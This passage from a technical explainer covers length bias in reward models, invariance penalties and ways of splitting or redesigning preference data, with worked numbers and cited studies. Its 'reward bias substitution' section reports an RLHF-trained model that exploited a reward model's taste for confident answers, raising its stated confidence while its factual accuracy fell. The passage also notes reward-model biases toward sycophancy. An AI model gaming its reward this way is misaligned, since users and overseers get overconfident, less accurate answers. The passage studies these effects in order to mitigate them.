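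As with differences in correctness, a difference in how often longer responses win would then not prove that annotators have different tastes. Suppose a longer response wins 70% of the time when it adds useful detail and 50% when it only adds padding. If half of the longer responses in one source are padding, they win 60% of the time overall. If three quarters are padding in another source, they win 55%, even though the annotators in both sources judge the same way. A penalty applied to length alone would discourage the model from rewarding detail, while a model that could tell detail from padding would incur no penalty and need no correction. A similar difference might explain why winners are so much longer in the coding part of HelpSteer3-Preference than in the multilingual part.

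There is good evidence that reward models favor longer responses more than this justifies. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models often disagreed with people when a rewrite made a response wordier without adding substance. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) studied preferences between answers to clinical questions, where extra detail might be expected to help. The preferred answers were longer, but preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for patient safety.

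Given this objection, a developer should aim to remove the reward for padding but keep the reward for detail, instead of aiming for a length weight of zero.

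## Can splitting or redesigning the data supply the missing variation?

Splitting preference datasets at random does not help rule out more shortcuts. By the linear theorem, three environments can rule out up to two shortcuts and 12 can rule out up to 11, but an environment counts only if its shortcuts relate to the label in a way that no weighted mix of the other environments reproduces. If a developer cuts each of three datasets into four random parts, the parts of each dataset share all its biases, so the 12 parts count as no more than the original three environments. Splitting also makes the penalty noisier, because each gradient is then averaged over a quarter as many pairs.

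### Splitting by topic, response generator or annotator

Splits by topic often produce different win rates. In HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, the gap in length between winners and losers was much larger for coding than for multilingual prompts. These differences may not supply the variation that the penalty needs, because a reward model can infer the topic from the prompt. If annotators like long answers about code and short answers in conversation, a flexible model can learn both preferences. Its predictions are then correct within each topic, and the penalty is zero.

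The same is true of a split by response generator if the model can recognize each generator's style. In general, a split based only on the text adds no differences for a model that can learn the expected label for every pair. A linear layer on frozen features is less flexible, so it might still incur a penalty. Treating each dataset as an environment has the same weakness if the datasets' prompts are easy to tell apart.

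The text usually doesn't reveal who judged a pair, so splitting by annotator is more promising. Suppose that in two groups of annotators, correctness adds 1 to the log-odds that they prefer a response. Suppose also that the second group adds 1 to the log-odds for the longer response, and that the correct response is longer in half of the pairs.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response wins | 73% | 69% |
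| Longer response wins | 50% | 69% |

The split shows that the groups differ in their taste for length, but it also makes correctness look slightly less reliable in the second group, where length sometimes overrides it. The best weight on correctness alone is 1.0 in one group and 0.8 in the other, so an exact constraint would reject correctness too. A moderate penalty would probably still help more than it hurts, because the variance of the longer-wins rate is about 22 times that of correctness.

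This is an instance of a general rule from Lin and colleagues, who show that a variable used for splitting must not be a direct cause or effect of the label. An annotator's identity is a direct cause. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) describes a tradeoff in which forcing a representation to be independent of the environment can discard information that predicts the label. The loss can be small if the environment affects the label only weakly. The paper instead gives each environment its own intercept, but in preference data an annotator's habit of scoring everything highly cancels because it raises the scores of both responses equally. Preference data would need a separate weight on response length for each annotator.

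If the developer grouped annotators by how often they chose the longer response, the groups would differ even if all the annotators had the same taste. PRISM has about 41 pairs per user, so each user's rate of choosing the longer response has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. Chance alone would put the top half of users about 12 points above the bottom half. Grouping users by something recorded independently of their choices, such as when they joined, avoids this problem.

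### Splits that depend on the label

Sorting annotators by their choices is a mild case of using the labels to make the split. A more direct method is environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, designed for merged data with no record of its sources. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary pooled model as a reference.
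2. Keep that model fixed and give every example a probability of belonging to each of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch with an invariance method on the two inferred environments.

If the reference model relies only on the shortcut, the split that most violates invariance puts the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other, which creates the largest possible contrast. On Colored MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments.

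The method goes wrong when the reference model relies mainly on the real feature. Suppose the correct response wins 700 of 1,000 pairs and, independently, the longer response wins 600. The pooled model gives correctness more weight than length, so it picks the correct response every time. The table shows the result of splitting the pairs into those the model ranks correctly and those it ranks wrongly.

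| | Pairs | Correct response won | Longer response won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 600 (60%) |
| Random half | 500 | 350 (70%) | 300 (60%) |
| Model ranked the pair correctly | 700 | 700 (100%) | 420 (60%) |
| Model ranked the pair wrongly | 300 | 0 (0%) | 180 (60%) |

Length now looks perfectly invariant and correctness looks like an extreme shortcut, so an invariance penalty would keep length and remove correctness.

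Creager and colleagues saw this failure when they reduced the label noise in Colored MNIST. With more than 20% noise, colour predicted the label better than shape did, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With less than 10%, shape was the better predictor, and EIIL failed while pooled training did well. In the preference datasets where the rate has been measured, the longer response wins only 56% to 63% of the time, so quality may well predict preference better than length does.

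EIIL has also worked on less artificial data. In toxic comment detection, it raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 61.6% to 67.0%, while a method given the group labels reached 69.8%. The inferred environments again separated the examples the reference model classified correctly from those it got wrong. However, the final stage minimized the loss on the worse environment instead of applying an IRM penalty, so this result does not show that the split would work with IRM.

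Lin and colleagues' impossibility theorem implies that no method of inferring environments from merged data alone can remove this risk entirely. EIIL relies on the assumption that the reference model has learned the shortcut.

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, requires extra information about each example, such as when or where it was collected. ZIN learns to split the data using only that information, again by making the invariance penalty as large as possible. They prove that, when the model selects from separate features, two conditions are necessary and sufficient for finding the invariant ones. The first is that no split based on the extra information changes how the invariant features relate to the label. The second is that, for every shortcut, at least one such split changes how that shortcut relates to the label. A split that can depend freely on the label breaks the first condition.

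ZIN's accuracy depends on how much extra information it is given. In one test, the task was to predict whether a person in a photograph was smiling, and the shortcut was gender. With one extra attribute, ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as pooled training. With seven, it was 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with environments based on gender itself. For preference data, the collection date might be suitable extra information if changes in the instructions over time altered annotators' attitude to length but not to quality.

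Two inferred environments also supply only one difference, however many shortcuts there are. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) proves that with two independent shortcuts, a split based on the stronger one leaves the weaker one with the same relation to the label in both groups. The paper tests this on digits with both a colour and a patch as shortcuts. When settings were chosen without test data, EIIL with the IRM penalty scored 50.6%, the same as pooled training. The paper's method, which makes more groups and reweights the labels within each, scored 62.5%. A classifier that used only the digit's shape could reach about 75%.

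Chen and colleagues also show that each label must make up the same proportion of every group. The groups EIIL produced on a sentence-pair dataset did not meet this condition: the ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. When the responses in each preference pair are in random order, the groups meet the condition as long as the split does not depend on which response comes first.

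### Inferred groups in RLHF

*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applies inferred groups to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage where a developer trains a language model against a reward model. A small classifier assigns each response a probability of belonging to one of two groups, and is trained to make the groups' average returns as different as possible. The language model is trained to raise its overall return while reducing that difference. An added penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and is stronger for responses in the group with the higher average return.

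They trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and on a summarization dataset. Human judges then compared the results with those of other training methods. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the new method won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Compared with | Harmful requests | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 57.4 / 17.3 | 38.5 / 12.1 | 74.3 / 14.3 |
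| PPO, a standard RLHF method | 65.8 / 8.4 | 38.0 / 9.5 | 44.2 / 30.8 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty for drifting | 38.7 / 25.8 | 28.5 / 10.8 | 37.1 / 20.2 |
| DPO, which needs no reward model | 30.5 / 26.5 | 30.3 / 13.2 | 32.1 / 22.3 |

Most of the gain came from the groups. When GPT-4 judged responses to harmful requests, the full method won 40.4% of comparisons against PPO with a fixed penalty and lost 25.9%. Without the group term, it won 31.1% and lost 30.1%. The advantage also held on prompts from other datasets. When summarizing news articles, the method lost to plain PPO 12.8% of the time, compared with 32.2% on the original data.

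These results are encouraging for RLHF, but they provide little evidence about an invariance penalty on a reward model. Zheng and colleagues trained the reward model in the usual way, so any length bias in it remained. Their groups separate easy examples from hard ones, and equal returns do not imply that length has the same relation to preference in both groups. The difference in returns may not be meaningful either, because the Bradley–Terry loss leaves the average score for each prompt arbitrary. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt changes the average return of that prompt's group without changing any predicted preferences.

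### Setting the longer-wins rate by design

A developer who already suspects that length is a spurious cue can create the variation deliberately. Suppose a source has 30,000 pairs and the longer response wins 62% of them. By choosing which pairs to keep, the developer can build environments of equal size and set how often the longer response wins in each. The 11,400 pairs in which the shorter response won limit how large these environments can be. The table gives the penalty for a pooled model that scores only length, calculated with the earlier formula $w^2V$.

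| Environments | Pairs kept | Variance $V$ | Pooled length weight | Mean penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three random thirds, 62% each | 30,000 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 40%, 50%, 70% | 24,400 | 0.0156 | 0.13 | 0.00028 |
| 40%, 70% | 25,300 | 0.0225 | 0.20 | 0.00091 |
| One balanced set, 50% | 22,800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Resampling to 40%, 50% and 70% discards 19% of the pairs but makes the variance 58 times that of the sources at 60%, 62% and 64%. Halving the length weight then requires a $\lambda$ of about 10 instead of 600, and the signal equals the sampling noise at about 15 pairs per environment instead of 880.

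The penalty itself is only about four times as large, because the resampled rates average 53%. Pooled training on these pairs gives length a weight of 0.13 instead of 0.49, so resampling removes most of the bias before the penalty has any effect. If the rates averaged exactly 50%, the pooled weight would be zero, leaving no bias for the penalty to correct.

The middle environment is also redundant. Each environment mixes pairs that the longer response won with pairs that it lost, so changing the rate moves the average difference between winners and losers along a straight line. The developer gets only one independent difference between environments, however many rates they choose. Ruling out five shortcuts this way would require varying each one separately, across at least six environments.

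Selecting pairs by whether the longer response won is another split that depends on the label, and it can make correctness look unstable. Suppose annotators ignore length, the correct response wins 65% of the time, and the longer response is the correct one in 70% of pairs. Longer responses then win 56% of the time. If we resample the pairs so that longer responses win 40%, 50% and 70% of the time, the correct response wins 59%, 63% and 70% of the time respectively, even though all the annotators judged the same way.

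Collecting new pairs avoids this, but the developer would have to get them labeled. The developer could ask a language model for short and long versions of both correct and wrong answers, then choose the pairs before anyone labels them. If the longer response is correct in 20%, 50% and 80% of pairs in three environments, the same annotators would choose the longer response 41%, 50% and 59% of the time. The variance of these rates is about 20 times that of the sources at 60%, 62% and 64%, and the annotators would still choose the correct response 65% of the time in each environment.

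### Controlling length directly

If a developer can measure a shortcut well enough to vary it, they can also balance it. For response length, giving more weight to pairs in which the shorter response won loses less information than discarding pairs in which the longer one won. If the longer response won in 62% of a source's pairs, the reweighted data are about as informative as 94% of the original pairs, while discarding leaves 76%. The gap grows with more shortcuts. With five independent shortcuts that each favor the winning response in 62% of pairs, balancing every combination by reweighting keeps the equivalent of 74% of the pairs, while discarding keeps 25%.

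Balancing can overcorrect when length is related to quality. In the example where annotators ignore length, forcing longer responses to win half the time would teach the model to prefer the shorter of two equally correct responses. It is better to give length its own term in the model during training and remove that term when scoring. The term would correctly receive a weight of zero here. This method works only if the rest of the model does not also learn length.

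For a known shortcut, then, direct control is simpler than designing environments and adding an invariance penalty. The penalty is still useful for shortcuts that nobody has identified, which resampling by length does not help with unless they happen to vary with length. A developer could therefore control the known shortcuts directly and leave the rest to the penalty, using the natural differences between sources. Those differences may be very small, as the earlier figures for lists show.

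### When removing one bias strengthens another

Controlling shortcuts one at a time can make a model rely more on the shortcuts that remain. Suppose length and lists have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and a linear regression gives each a weight of 1. If the developer forces the length weight to zero and refits the model, the weight on lists rises to 1.5, because lists now also stand in for length.

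*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found on synthetic data that penalizing a known shortcut worked when the shortcut was correlated only with concepts the model already knew, but failed when it was correlated with unknown concepts, since the model then had no other way to represent them. One common penalty, which favours using few features, even moved all the weight onto the shortcut.

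Lamparth and colleagues call the equivalent problem in RLHF "reward bias substitution". They trained a small Llama model against a strong reward model, with and without a deduction for length. The largest deduction shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended factual questions from 56% to 41%. Without the deduction, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The deduction probably had this effect because hedging takes extra words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

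Ordinary tests of a reward model can miss this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can give identical results on a fixed test set, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. To tell them apart, a developer has to train a model or select responses with the corrected reward, then measure several biases in the result. None of the 30 published mitigation works they surveyed reported enough evidence to distinguish the three outcomes.

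Targeted corrections can still be worthwhile. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in five high-quality reward models. Adjusting a model's internal features after training reduced the targeted biases without lowering the quality of the reward. When tested by selecting the highest-scoring of several responses, this correction improved results for four of five reward models.

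An invariance penalty could cause substitution too, by shifting weight onto shortcuts that have the same bias in every source. *Reward Bias Substitution* did not test invariance penalties, so how often this happens is unknown.

### The case for interventions

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that developers should change how they collect preference data instead of relying on better training methods. A reward model has to predict what people would prefer if one property of a response changed. Ordinary data can support such predictions only if properties occur in enough different combinations, and if the people who judge one kind of response do not differ systematically from those who judge another.

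They tested whether different combinations are needed on UltraFeedback, using its scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated the labels from a true reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They then resampled the data to vary the correlation between the two qualities, with 15,000 training pairs each time.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the two qualities conflict |
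|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The two qualities' scores have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset. If the scores were normally distributed, the qualities would favour different responses in 28% of pairs at that correlation, compared with 50% if they were uncorrelated. A designed dataset could therefore contain nearly twice as many such pairs.

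A further experiment used HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, each on their own kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained models to predict both judgements, using synthetic labels for the missing combinations of judgement and prompt. When the training data paired each judgement only with its usual prompts, every model scored below 55% on the unusual combinations. The best model reached 58.9% when 10% of the training pairs had an unusual combination, and 63.7% when half did. This model also learned to hide which objective a pair came from, but that did not help when the training data had no unusual combinations.

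Treating datasets as environments can confound the effects of prompts and annotators. If one source has only coding prompts and another has only conversations, a difference in length bias could come from the prompts or from the annotators, and we could not tell which from the data. Having each group of annotators label some of the other group's pairs would do more to resolve this than adding another source with its own prompts.

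Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose generating pairs of responses that differ in a single property, choosing the pairs the model is least certain about, and asking annotators to explain their choices. The main difficulty is changing one property of a text without changing others. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that if edits covered every shortcut, a model that ignored every edit would rely only on the real features, but in practice any set of edits covers only some shortcuts. The counterexamples that Bharadwaj and colleagues added to Skywork, for example, covered only some.
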